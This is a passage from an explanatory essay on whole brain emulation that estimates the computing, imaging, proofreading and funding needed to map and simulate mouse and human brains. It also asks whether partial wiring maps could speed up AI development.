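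The chips also have to hold the model and read it fast enough. At 16 bytes per synapse, a model of a human brain takes up 2.7 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and can read about 3 terabytes per second. If the program updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, it has to read all 2.7 petabytes for each update.

| What sets the number of chips | H100s for a mouse | H100s for a human |
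|---|---|---|
| Space to hold the synapses | 44 | 34,000 |
| Arithmetic | 270 | 209,000 |
| Speed of reading memory | 12,000 | 9 million |

These counts are for running the detailed model in real time. Fewer chips could still run it, but more slowly, as long as it fits in their memory. Schons, writing for Asimov Press, estimates that a model with the simplest neurons would need far fewer, about 20 chips for a mouse and 20,000 for a human. That many H100s would have 1.6 terabytes of memory for the mouse and 1.6 petabytes for the human, both within the survey's estimates of what each brain needs. His figures therefore seem to be the number of chips that could store the model. He adds that the chips in a human simulation would spend most of their time moving data.

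Newer chips have more memory, but the speed of reading from it has improved much more slowly than the speed of arithmetic. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak arithmetic speed has grown roughly 3-fold every two years, memory speed 1.6-fold, and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, these rates compound to increases of about 240-fold, 10-fold and 5-fold, respectively.

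The links between chips matter because a human neuron has about 2,000 synapses on average, by the counts used here, and the cells it contacts may be on many different chips. Each spike could require hundreds of messages. The chips also have to stay synchronized, so they can run only as fast as the slowest one. Placing strongly connected neurons on the same chip and sending spikes in batches both reduce the traffic. Batching is possible because a real spike takes about a millisecond to have an effect. Even so, Cremonesi and Schurmann (2020), in *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models*, found that memory speed and delays between chips were key bottlenecks for every type of neuron model they studied.

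### Updating only the active synapses

Most of these updates are unnecessary. Cortical neurons fire about one to five times a second on average, so in nearly all of the 10,000 steps, no spike reaches a given synapse. Its state still changes between spikes, but by a known formula. Suppose a synapse has used up some of its neurotransmitter and a fraction R is left. After a time Δt without a spike, the fraction is

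R(Δt) = 1 − (1 − R) e^(−Δt/τ)

where τ is the recovery time. An event-driven program ignores the synapse until the next spike arrives, and then uses the formula to catch up.

Catching a synapse up at each spike takes roughly 100 operations. At one spike per second, a synapse needs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000, and all the synapses in a human brain need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The five-compartment neurons still need constant updates, which take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so the total falls about 44-fold, to 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a drop of several orders of magnitude for every organism, even with these neurons. For a human brain, that doesn't fit their own figure for computation per neuron, which would limit the drop to about 47-fold even if the synapses needed no computation.

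About 5,000 H100s could now do the arithmetic, but it would still take 34,000 to store the synapses, since an idle synapse takes up as much memory as an active one. Adding long-term plasticity could double the memory needed, because each synapse would also need a record of its recent activity.

Point neurons allow a larger reduction in computation. If all the synapses on a neuron follow the same time course, the program can add their effects together and store one total per neuron, as Shiu's fly model does. Each spike then requires about one addition per synapse. If each neuron also needs five operations per step, simulating a human brain would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of the figure in the first table.

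Event-driven programs have to keep track of events, and in a densely connected network with high firing rates, this extra work can cancel out the computation they save. They also read memory in small, scattered pieces, which is much slower than reading it in order.

Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons, are designed to work this way. IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, had a million neurons and 256 million synapses. Intel's Hala Point system has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. That is about 16 times as many neurons as a mouse has, but only around 110 synapses per neuron. Matching the human synapse count would take over 1,300 such systems. Specialised hardware is also a risky choice while nobody knows which neuron model a copy needs.

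### The 2008 forecasts

For most of the levels of detail in their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a million dollars would buy enough computing power to run a human brain in real time. They extended two trends in the computing power a dollar buys, which grows tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Slower trend | Faster trend |
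|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4. Spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7. Proteome | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8. Protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 10³⁰ | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

The table's figure for spiking networks, 10¹⁸, appears to be a mistake. Multiplying 10¹⁵ connections by 10 operations and 1,000 steps per second gives 10¹⁹. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* repeats the 10¹⁸ figure. Correcting it moves the dates to about 2048 and 2023 and brings the estimate close to the modern ones.

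The figure for electrophysiology is much higher than the survey's five-compartment estimate, mainly because Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10¹⁵ compartments, or about 10,000 per neuron.

So far, prices have followed the slower trend. Zanichelli and colleagues put the supercomputer El Capitan at 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2024, and a typical supercomputer at $600 million. At that price, a million dollars buys about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. On the faster trend, it would have bought over 300 times as much by 2019. On the slower trend, it would have bought about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2024, roughly half the actual figure. If the slower trend holds, a billion-dollar project could start about 19 years earlier than a million-dollar one, in 2029 for a spiking network and 2049 for electrophysiology.

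Memory has fallen further behind. The roadmap projected that by 2019 a million dollars would buy the 8 petabytes needed for a spiking network, but all of El Capitan has only 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. Cheaper kinds of storage exist, but they are too slow for a model that constantly reads its synapse data.

### Matching a brain's abilities

A much lower figure, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* The report estimates the computing needed to do what a brain can do, rather than to copy one. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts the figure and describes it as the computing needed to replicate "brain-like competence in a brain-like way".

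One of Carlsmith's methods multiplies the number of spikes arriving at synapses each second by the operations each spike requires. This resembles the event-driven count and also gives about 10¹⁵ operations per second, assuming 170 trillion synapses, one spike per second at each synapse and six operations per spike. The detailed copy needs 14,000 times more, partly because it updates idle synapses and partly because it reproduces biology that might not affect how well a brain performs a task.

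Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is a poor guide to the hardware a copy would need. About 15 H100s could supply that much from their ordinary arithmetic units, but their combined memory would hold less than a thousandth of a human brain's synapses at 16 bytes each.

### What has been run

In November 2025, a team led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute and Tadashi Yamazaki of Japan's University of Electro-Communications presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. According to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), the simulation had almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. Each neuron was modeled as a branching tree of compartments. *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) reports that one second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute.

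GeekWire (2025) gives Fugaku's speed as more than 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If the whole machine had run at that speed for 32 seconds, it would have done about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 700 times the first table's estimate for one second of an entire mouse brain. The true number was probably much lower, because simulations rarely reach a machine's peak speed. But the comparison shows how far the formula can underestimate the hardware a detailed model needs.

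The university calls the simulation a "virtual copy" of the cortex, which is misleading because no connectome of a whole mouse cortex exists. The modellers used the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections between regions, so they could give the model realistic kinds of neurons and typical pathways, but not the wiring of any particular mouse. Yamazaki was more careful, telling Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News that it was a technical feat but "only the first step".

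Researchers at Fudan University have run a much simpler model with as many neurons as a human brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a run with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. At an average of seven spikes per neuron per second, each simulated second took 65 seconds to compute. Schons describes a 2024 run that took 120 seconds per simulated second and simulated about five minutes of brain activity.

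*Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes the same group's software, gives the cluster's total graphics memory as 224 terabytes. That is less than 5 bytes per synapse, and the detailed model needs 16. The simulation's time step was 1 millisecond, ten times longer than in the survey's estimates. It had about 28% of the survey's number of synapses for a human brain, and its makers guessed the connections between neurons from a coarse MRI scan of one of the researchers.

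The Fudan group also fitted its model to functional MRI recordings, which track changes in blood flow as the brain works. These recordings are slow and average over huge numbers of neurons, so even a good match can't show whether the individual connections are right. The amount of computation in a run can't show this either, because it depends mainly on the number of neurons and synapses, their equations and how often the neurons fire. If the connections were scrambled but the firing rates stayed the same, the program would do about as much arithmetic, even though the network might no longer do anything useful.

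Computing power alone isn't enough to copy even a small brain. Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple neurons, more than six times as many as a worm has. The worm's wiring diagram dates from the same decade, but modellers still lack the measurements they need to copy the worm's brain faithfully.

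## How long would it take to map a whole mouse brain, and a human one?

The time needed to image a brain depends on its size, the number of microscopes and how fast each one works:

T = V / (M × v)

V is the brain's volume, M is the number of microscopes, and v is the volume each microscope images in a year. V divided by v is the time one microscope would need, measured in instrument-years. Ten microscopes would finish in a tenth of that time if the tissue can be divided among them.

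Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a multi-beam electron microscope could average up to 200 million voxels per second after downtime. At that rate, it would record 6.3 × 10¹⁵ voxels a year, or 6.3 mm³ of tissue at 10 nm resolution. A mouse brain of 500 mm³ would take about 80 instrument-years, and a human brain of 1.2 million mm³ about 190,000. Nobody has imaged a whole mouse brain at this resolution. The mouse figure is a projection, although people sometimes describe it as a finished scan in which 20 microscopes ran for four years.

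The table repeats the calculation for the other methods, using the speeds given earlier.

| Method | mm³ per instrument per year | Instrument-years, mouse | Instrument-years, human | Basis for the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission EM, automated | 0.33 | 1,500 | 3.6 million | Measured over 6 months |
| Scanning EM, 61 beams | 1.1 | 440 | 1.05 million | Measured over 326 days |
| Transmission EM with beam deflection | 2.5 | 200 | 480,000 | Projected |
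| Multi-beam EM at 200 million voxels per second | 6.3 | 80 | 190,000 | Projected |
| LICONN (16-fold expansion) | 1.3 | 390 | 940,000 | Scaled up from 6.5 hours |
| LICONN's voxels at ExA-SPIM's peak speed | 71 | 7 | 17,000 | Hypothetical |
| Light sheet with dissolving gel, 4.5-fold expansion | 106 | 4.7 | 11,400 | Hypothetical |

At the speeds demonstrated so far, expansion microscopy is no faster than electron microscopy. The methods in the last two rows would be much faster, but nobody has shown that either would work. ExA-SPIM resolves about 1 micrometre at best. Expanding the tissue 16-fold would improve that to about 63 nm, which is still too coarse for the thinnest axons. The dissolving-gel microscope's resolution might also be coarser than the small voxels it records.

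Microscopes also differ in price, so Collins and colleagues calculated how fast $100 million worth of each kind could image a brain. That would buy 200 beam-deflection microscopes, which would image a mouse brain in about eight months, or a year if they ran only 65% of the time. They would need 1,667 years for a human brain. The same money would buy 333 of the dissolving-gel microscopes, which would image a mouse brain in five days and a human brain in 34 years, if the resolution proved good enough. The five days don't include preparing the tissue, which takes up to a week for the expansion alone.

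Collins and colleagues estimate that 200 automated cutting machines would need more than 11 years just to cut a human brain into sections, but under two days for a mouse brain. The estimate assumes that each machine cuts about 4,000 sections a day, each measuring 3 × 3 mm. The system that achieved that pace cut sections with one-ninth of that area.

### Why forecasts for the mouse differ so much

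In 2023, Wellcome, a British charity that funds research, published *Scaling up connectomics*, a plan for mapping a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. It recommends a target of 10 to 15 years and estimates that manual proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. According to Schons, writing for Asimov Press, the plan would run 20 microscopes for about five years and take up to 17 years in all. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading $7–21 billion. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (2024), Andrew Payne of E11 Bio, which develops the protein barcodes described earlier, reports that the same plan includes $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images.

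Schons wrote in January 2026 that recent advances could allow a complete map of a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. The advances he cites are expansion microscopy, E11 Bio's barcodes, and PATHFINDER, Google's software for joining the fragments of a neuron.

The two forecasts are fairly similar for imaging. Wellcome's 20 microscopes running for five years make 100 instrument-years, close to the 80 calculated above and less than a quarter of what the 61-beam microscope would need at its measured speed. If Wellcome was too optimistic about imaging, correcting its estimate would add perhaps a billion dollars. Nearly all the difference between the forecasts comes from proofreading.

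Wellcome's cost range works out at $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year. PATHFINDER was estimated earlier to reduce the work to between 3,300 and 3,700 person-years, which would cost $230 million to $780 million at those rates. That is a large saving, but it is still more than twice Schons's total budget, even without the cost of imaging. Schons also says that PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Reducing Wellcome's figure by that factor leaves 1,250 person-years, or about $90–260 million. A $100 million project would therefore need barcodes or better software to eliminate most of the proofreading that PATHFINDER leaves.

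Schons gives a higher figure later in the same essay. Assuming that proofreading becomes essentially automatic, he expects the first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and later ones tens of millions because the microscopes would already be paid for. His earlier, lower figure matches a target that E11 Bio had already set. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* reports that E11 Bio expected to deliver a mouse connectome, with collaborators, in five years for $100 million. Schons's forecast is therefore probably not independent of E11 Bio's.

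According to Payne, E11 Bio's schedule requires the volume of tissue and the number of distinct barcodes to each grow about tenfold every year, starting in December 2024. The first PRISM volume was 0.01 mm³, so five tenfold increases would reach 1,000 mm³, twice the size of a mouse brain. But the results E11 Bio published in 2025 still covered 0.01 mm³, and only about half the cells in that volume carried any barcode.

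The number of barcodes may be easier to increase, because each new protein doubles the number of combinations. If all combinations were equally likely, the chance that a neuron had a unique barcode would be e^(−N/K), where N is the number of neurons and K the number of barcodes. For 70 million neurons, 30 proteins would give about a billion barcodes, and 94% of the neurons would have a unique one. Real barcodes are far from equally likely, so a whole brain might need more proteins, although software can tolerate duplicates that are far apart.

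Barcodes also slow imaging. PRISM needed 12 rounds of staining and imaging to read 18 proteins. If every round took as long as a full scan, the 4.7 instrument-years for the fastest hypothetical microscope would become 56. Researchers might save time by imaging the barcodes more coarsely than the cell outlines. But Collins and colleagues found few measurements of how much resolution barcodes can replace.

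Other work supports the idea that proofreading can become much cheaper. Collins and colleagues describe RoboEM, software that follows axons through electron microscope images and corrects errors in an existing segmentation. Its developers estimated that the computing cost 400 times less than paying people for corrections of similar accuracy. Like PATHFINDER, it still made mistakes, and its developers tested it on small samples.

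Wellcome's estimate of 100,000 person-years may also have been too low. It works out to about three hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, whereas Schons says that a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. The average should be lower than 40 hours because about 52 million of the neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of these are very small. But if the other 18 million took 40 hours each, they alone would need 360,000 person-years. The figures for the fly agree better. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* reports about 33 person-years of proofreading, or 28 minutes for each of the 140,000 neurons, and Schons gives a range of 20 to 30 minutes.

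Only one part of either forecast has been demonstrated at close to the necessary scale. Electron microscopes have imaged about one cubic millimetre at synaptic resolution, or 1/500 of a mouse brain. The largest LICONN volume is about 1/500,000 of a mouse brain, and the PRISM volume is about 1/50,000. The dissolving-gel microscope has imaged 32 cubic millimetres, but too coarsely for a full connectome.

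The MICrONS project, which mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, also gives some idea of the money and time this work takes. The New York Times describes the project as part of a $100 million effort that the American government began in 2016. The main results appeared in 2025, with about 1% of the neurons proofread. Schons's forecast allows the same sum and about half the time for a volume 500 times larger. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the MICrONS money also paid for recording the mouse's brain activity and for developing methods that later projects can reuse. Still, a forecast based on recent demonstrations can easily leave out the years a large team spends making each step reliable.

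### Could a neuron cost one dollar?

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs roughly $100 per neuron. A summary on their website projects that the cost will fall to about $1 by 2030. At that price, mapping the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost $70 million, and mapping the 86 billion in a human brain would cost $86 billion.

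The overall trend doesn't support this date. The cost fell from $16,500 in 1986 to $100 in 2024, halving about every five years. At that pace it would be around $45 in 2030 and would not reach $1 until the late 2050s. To reach $1 by 2030, it would have to halve every 11 months. Comparing only two years can miss a recent acceleration, but the forecast depends on a new technology breaking the trend.

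The technology would be automated proofreading. Once it exists, Schons expects a fruit fly connectome to cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, or about one or two dollars for each of the fly's 140,000 neurons. The $1 figure is best understood as an estimate of the cost per neuron when people no longer have to correct the tracing. For small brains, that seems quite possible within several years.

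The same price per neuron doesn't apply to mammals, because their neurons are larger and further apart. The table divides each brain's volume by its number of neurons and assumes that a cubic millimetre costs the same in every animal.

| Brain | Volume per neuron | Cost per neuron, if a zebrafish neuron costs $1 | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larval zebrafish | 800 µm³ | $1 | $100,000 |
| Mouse | 7,100 µm³ | $9 | $625 million |
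| Human | 14,000 µm³ | $17 | $1.5 trillion |

This adjustment is crude, because a large facility could work more cheaply per cubic millimetre than a small laboratory, while longer axons would make errors in each neuron more likely. But it shows that a cost of $1 per neuron in a fish doesn't mean a mouse brain would cost $70 million to map, or a human brain $86 billion.

The two species differ in the same way on cost. Proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, according to Schons. He calculates that producing a whole connectome for about a billion dollars would require a total cost of $10 per neuron in the mouse and one cent in the human. Costs would therefore have to fall at least a hundredfold for the mouse and at least 100,000-fold for the human.

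Forecasters also disagree about the cost of storage, but for a simpler reason. Collins and colleagues estimate that the raw images of a mouse brain, at one byte per 18 nm voxel, would take up 86 petabytes and fit on about $940,000 worth of hard disks at 2023 prices. Payne, citing Wellcome's report, says that storing the images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. Wellcome's plan produces about 500 petabytes, roughly six times as much data, which explains part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from paying a company to keep the data available for years instead of just buying disks. Compressing the images as they arrive would reduce either cost, so storage shouldn't prevent a mouse project. For a human brain, Collins and colleagues' method gives $2.3 billion for the disks alone.

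### Who is paying for this?

The largest public programme aimed at this goal is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched in 2023. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it has $150 million for 11 projects over five years. Schons writes that it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and build the infrastructure for a complete mouse brain map by 2033.

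One of the 11 projects is a $33 million effort led by Harvard, with Google and several universities, to image and proofread 10 mm³ of mouse hippocampus. Zanichelli and colleagues report that changes in NIH's priorities in early 2025 seem to have affected the project's funding, though the technical work appeared to be continuing without NIH support. The funding change might delay the best available test of whether the whole process, including proofreading, works at ten times the size of the MICrONS sample.

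The Allen Institute leads another project, which received about $6.1 million in its first year to image up to 10 mm³ of tissue, including connections between the cortex and deeper regions. The team plans to use two 91-beam microscopes over five years. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 such microscopes. Simple scaling gives 84 to 100, because a mouse brain is 42 to 50 times the size of 10 mm³. But at the voxel rates used earlier, two microscopes could image 10 mm³ in less than two years, so the lower count could still be enough if much of the project's five years is spent on development rather than imaging.

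Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a 2024 award for which the laboratory requested £15.2 million of equipment. The main item is Britain's first multi-beam scanning electron microscope. A major centre for connectomics was only then acquiring one, which shows how far the field is from running dozens in parallel.

The workforce is also small. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that no more than 5,000 others work in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. Proofreading a mouse brain with PATHFINDER would take about 700 people working full-time for five years. The consortium that proofread the fly brain had 287 researchers in more than 76 laboratories, plus volunteers, but most of them contributed only part of their time. Wellcome's figure of 100,000 person-years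 is equivalent to 10,000 people working for a decade.

Zanichelli and colleagues also say that global funding for basic neuroscience has averaged only about $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years. They must be defining the field narrowly, since NIH alone spends several billion dollars a year on neuroscience, but the figure is still a useful rough measure of the money this kind of work could draw on. At that rate, a mouse project costing several hundred million dollars over five years would be large but affordable, while a human project costing $100 billion would use up two centuries of funding.

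Funding may also affect how the work is organised. Academic laboratories do most connectomics, on grants that last a few years. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that a mouse connectome probably needs one large central facility, and they recommend more organisations like E11 Bio, a non-profit with a single technical goal. Wellcome's plan would also concentrate imaging in a handful of centres, but spread the later software work much more widely.

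### Past forecasts

The best-known failed forecast in this field came from Henry Markram, the founder of the Blue Brain Project, who said in a 2009 talk in Oxford that researchers could build a human brain within ten years. Blue Brain's model of rat cortex, published in 2024, has 4.2 million neurons, about 1/20,000 of the number in a human brain. Markram was forecasting a model with statistically generated wiring, which would have needed no scan of a whole brain, so a forecast for a copy based on a scan has to allow for more steps.

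The 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom has held up better, but its dates were only for when the computing power would become affordable. They aren't forecasts of a working copy, because that also requires a scan, which cheaper computers don't bring any closer.

The estimate of a 50% chance of whole brain emulation by 2064 probably comes from a model that Sandberg published in 2014. People sometimes credit the estimate to the roadmap, but this is probably a mistake, because the roadmap's dates are not probabilities. Sandberg's model repeatedly drew random values for uncertain quantities and recorded when each simulated history produced an emulation. A date from such a model depends heavily on the ranges its author chose, and it can't account for obstacles the author left out.

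Forecasts for mapping have also tended to be too early. SYNAPSE, for instance, missed its 2024 target for a much coarser map of the human brain. Collins and colleagues cite a 2020 proposal to map a whole mouse brain as support for the view that electron microscopy could do so within a decade. Six years after that proposal, the largest proofread projects are still working towards 10 mm³.

Forecasts have erred in both directions. Wellcome's report estimated that proofreading would take 100,000 person-years, but within about two years, later estimates had cut that to a few thousand. Forecasters seem to do worst on tasks that depend on software, because one new program can change the cost of an entire step. Imaging has improved more steadily because expanding it means building, buying and maintaining more microscopes.

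### Is a decade or two enough for a mouse?

Imaging a mouse brain no longer requires a new invention. About 300 of the slowest microscopes in the first table, whose speed is an average over a completed project, would finish in five years and cost $75 million at $250,000 each. Forty of the faster beam-deflection microscopes would finish in the same time for $20 million if they reached their projected speed. Staff, buildings and repairs would add a lot to these costs, and the team would have to keep far more sections intact than anyone has so far.

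Collins and colleagues judge that mapping a whole mouse brain with electron microscopy is feasible in "the next decade or so", given at least several hundred million dollars and a solution to automated tracing. They give the same timeframe for expansion microscopy if its methods mature. Its main obstacle, they say, is the lack of a reliable way to cut expanded tissue and realign it across the cuts. Having two routes improves the odds, though both depend on better tracing.

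One decade looks barely long enough. If the infrastructure that BRAIN CONNECTS is working towards were ready in 2033 and imaging took five years, the images would be complete in 2038. Proofreading could start before then, but proofreaders can't finish long axons until the tissue at both ends has been imaged. Two decades should be enough if a funder commits several hundred million dollars early in that period. The $150 million for BRAIN CONNECTS is less than that and is spread over 11 projects.

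The result would be a connectome of one mouse, without much of the information needed to emulate its brain. Schons expects a convincing emulation of a mouse in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, if researchers first succeed with an animal with fewer than a million neurons. He allows that it could take ten years longer and cost ten times as much. Since a full map may not exist before the late 2030s, the later part of his range is more believable.

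### Is it enough for a human?

Two decades is far too short to map a human brain with demonstrated methods. Imaging it by electron microscopy would take 190,000 instrument-years, so finishing in ten years would require 19,000 microscopes. At $4 million each, the price of the 61-beam model, the microscopes would cost $76 billion.

Steady improvement would help, but probably not in time. Zanichelli and colleagues say that data acquisition in neuroscience has improved about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. If imaging speed improved at that rate, microscopes in 2046 would be 25 times faster, and a ten-year scan started then would need 760 of them and end in 2056.

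A breakthrough in expansion microscopy could change this. If the hypothetical 4.5-fold method worked as projected, 1,000 microscopes could image a human brain in a little over 11 years. They would cost $300 million in total, at the $300,000 each that Collins and colleagues assume. The price of the microscopes would no longer be an obstacle, but the images might not be sharp enough, and it might not be possible to cut, expand and stain over a litre of brain tissue without losing the connections between pieces. Researchers could test whether the images are sharp enough by imaging a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex this way and checking the traced axons against electron microscopy.

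Proofreading would still be far too slow. At the 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour that Schons reports for PATHFINDER, a human brain would take about 9 million person-years. Even if software reduced the human work by another factor of 1,000, the job would take about 9,000 person-years. That reduction would be larger than the one from Wellcome's estimate to PATHFINDER, although software can improve quickly and one good program would work for every later brain.

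The Allen Institute rules out electron microscopy of an entire human brain. Collins and colleagues consider it unlikely "for a very long time", but they think expansion microscopy might produce a human connectome in about 25 to 50 years. They call this estimate highly uncertain and recommend exploring X-ray methods before anyone makes an enormous investment.

Schons is more optimistic. He expects the first human brain emulation by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars, but says it could be delayed by 20 to 50 years, to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. He multiplies the cost of a mouse connectome by 1,000 to get about $100 billion for the first human connectome, which is more than his estimate for the whole emulation. The connectome figure is based on current prices for microscopes and storage, so the emulation estimate must depend on those prices falling substantially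 before the work begins.

Schons has in mind a generic brain based on data pooled from many individuals. Copying one person would require doing all the imaging described here on that person's brain, and the scan would destroy the tissue. If a section were lost or a stain failed, the team could not substitute someone else's tissue, because it would not hold the same memories. Researchers would almost certainly map several mouse brains and at least one human brain without serious losses before attempting such a copy, so a date before the late 2040s is very unlikely at the present pace.

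## Could partial knowledge of the wiring speed up AI without a full copy?

Much of an adult brain's wiring depends on what the brain has experienced, but its learning procedure may be far simpler than the wiring it produces. If AI developers could work out that procedure from a small piece of tissue, they could run it on their own data. Connectomics might then help AI long before anyone could copy a human brain.

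### A simple algorithm behind complicated wiring

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that some of the brain's mechanisms may be too tangled to explain. He compares them to an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson produced in the 1990s by artificial evolution. The circuit used only 37 logic gates to do something that seemed impossible with those parts, apparently by exploiting side effects such as electromagnetic coupling. Neurons also have many side effects that evolution could have used.

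However, it should be much easier to understand what a circuit achieves than how it works, because evolution favours circuits that exploit some regularity in the animal's surroundings. Byrnes's example is the lobster stomach circuit mentioned earlier. Biologists have known the wiring of its thirty or so neurons for decades and still can't fully explain how it works, but it only produces a rhythm, which a programmer can generate with one line of code.

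Byrnes also assumes that the neocortex is roughly uniform and uses the same general method everywhere to predict its inputs and choose rewarding actions. If so, developers would need to understand one algorithm instead of thousands of circuits. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety series just finished*, he compares this to knowing how to train a convolutional network, a common type of image-recognition software, without knowing what each of its millions of weights does. He is less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, which may contain many special-purpose instincts. He calls his expectation that this understanding could lead to AGI within a few decades a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

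The lobster circuit is an easy case because anyone who records from it can see what it does, but nobody can yet describe a patch of cortex's computation precisely enough to write the code. The argument also makes wiring diagrams less important, since a developer who knows what a circuit is for may not need its diagram.

### What a genome can specify

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, gives a separate reason to think that something much simpler than the wiring produces it. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, each worth 2 bits, so it can hold at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. Zador assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each. Naming each synapse's target takes about 37 bits, as before, so listing every connection would take

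10¹¹ × 10³ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times more than the genome can hold, or about a million times if we use the 170 trillion synapses assumed earlier. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, such as which cell types should connect, rather than a list of connections.

The arithmetic is convincing, but the rules could still be very complicated, because 0.75 gigabytes is far more than a typical learning algorithm takes up. The argument also doesn't apply to small animals. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that a full table of connections among the worm's 302 neurons would take 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold 200 million. The worm's genome could therefore specify each connection individually. This fits Byrnes's suggestion that the principles of human intelligence may be easier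 to understand than those of a worm's nervous system.

Zador and Byrnes disagree about what AI should borrow from the brain. Zador thinks most animal behaviour comes from wiring present at birth, not from a clever learning algorithm. A colt can walk within hours, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows typical of their own species. On this view, developers should look for wiring rules that prepare a network to learn.

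Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested the idea in artificial networks. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a much smaller "genomic" network to reproduce its weights. The small network took labels for any two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them. They alternated between the two kinds of training until the generated weights worked well on their own. With 322-fold compression, the generated network identified 94% of digits before any further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained one.

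The compression gave the generated networks a head start, but on a harder set of images they improved at the same rate as ordinary networks that had reached the same accuracy. Rules derived from images of digits slightly slowed learning on images of clothing, although rules for the early layers of a deeper network helped it learn a new set of images. These experiments show that compact rules can specify a useful network, but the rules came from trained software rather than a brain.

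### Where AI's ideas have come from

The history of AI gives less reason to expect wiring diagrams to help much. Zador himself attributes much of the progress in neural networks to faster computers and larger datasets, and says modern networks closely resemble those of three decades earlier. In *Where are the cores in this thing?*, Gardner calls their architectures "effective but non-neuromorphic", meaning that they don't follow the brain's design. In 2019, Zador wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old's abilities in language. Large language models have since overtaken a four-year-old in many uses of language, mainly through scale and better training, though they need far more words than a child hears.

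Neuroscience has still contributed important ideas to AI. Convolutional networks drew partly on the discovery that visual neurons respond to small patches of the scene, and reinforcement learning drew on studies of how animals learn from rewards. But researchers found these broad principles by recording from neurons or watching behaviour, without a map of the synapses.

Wiring maps have rarely revealed an algorithm by themselves. Byrnes quotes a passage from the book *The Idea of the Brain* about a 2017 map of a motion-detecting circuit in the fly. The map showed which synapses were excitatory and which were inhibitory, but it did not settle which of two long-standing models of motion detection was correct. Byrnes says he has not checked the book's references. Similarly, the worm's wiring diagram alone hasn't explained its behaviour.

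### What MICrONS delivered for AI

The most direct attempt to improve AI with a wiring map was MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks). IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, paid for it. Chiu (2018), in *Teasing Out the Mysteries of the Brain to Enhance Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the teams had to use what they learned from their map to improve AI. David Markowitz, the programme's manager, noted that a person who sees a Segway once recognises the next one. Software at the time needed hundreds of examples. Machine learning groups joined the teams to build artificial networks from the neuroscientists' findings.

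MICrONS gave neuroscience a wiring map, recordings of activity from the same tissue, and better tools. Its benefits for AI are much less clear. *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, an essay in The Transmitter by a former manager of the programme, says that its researchers founded 12 companies, which raised $170 million and have so far generated $350 million in exits, such as sales. This shows that the programme trained people and produced technology that investors wanted, but not that studying the cortex led to a better learning algorithm. The essay doesn't name such an algorithm, although one would have supported its proposal for a new $1 billion institute for studying intelligence. AI probably contributed more to MICrONS than it gained from it, because neural networks did most of the tracing.

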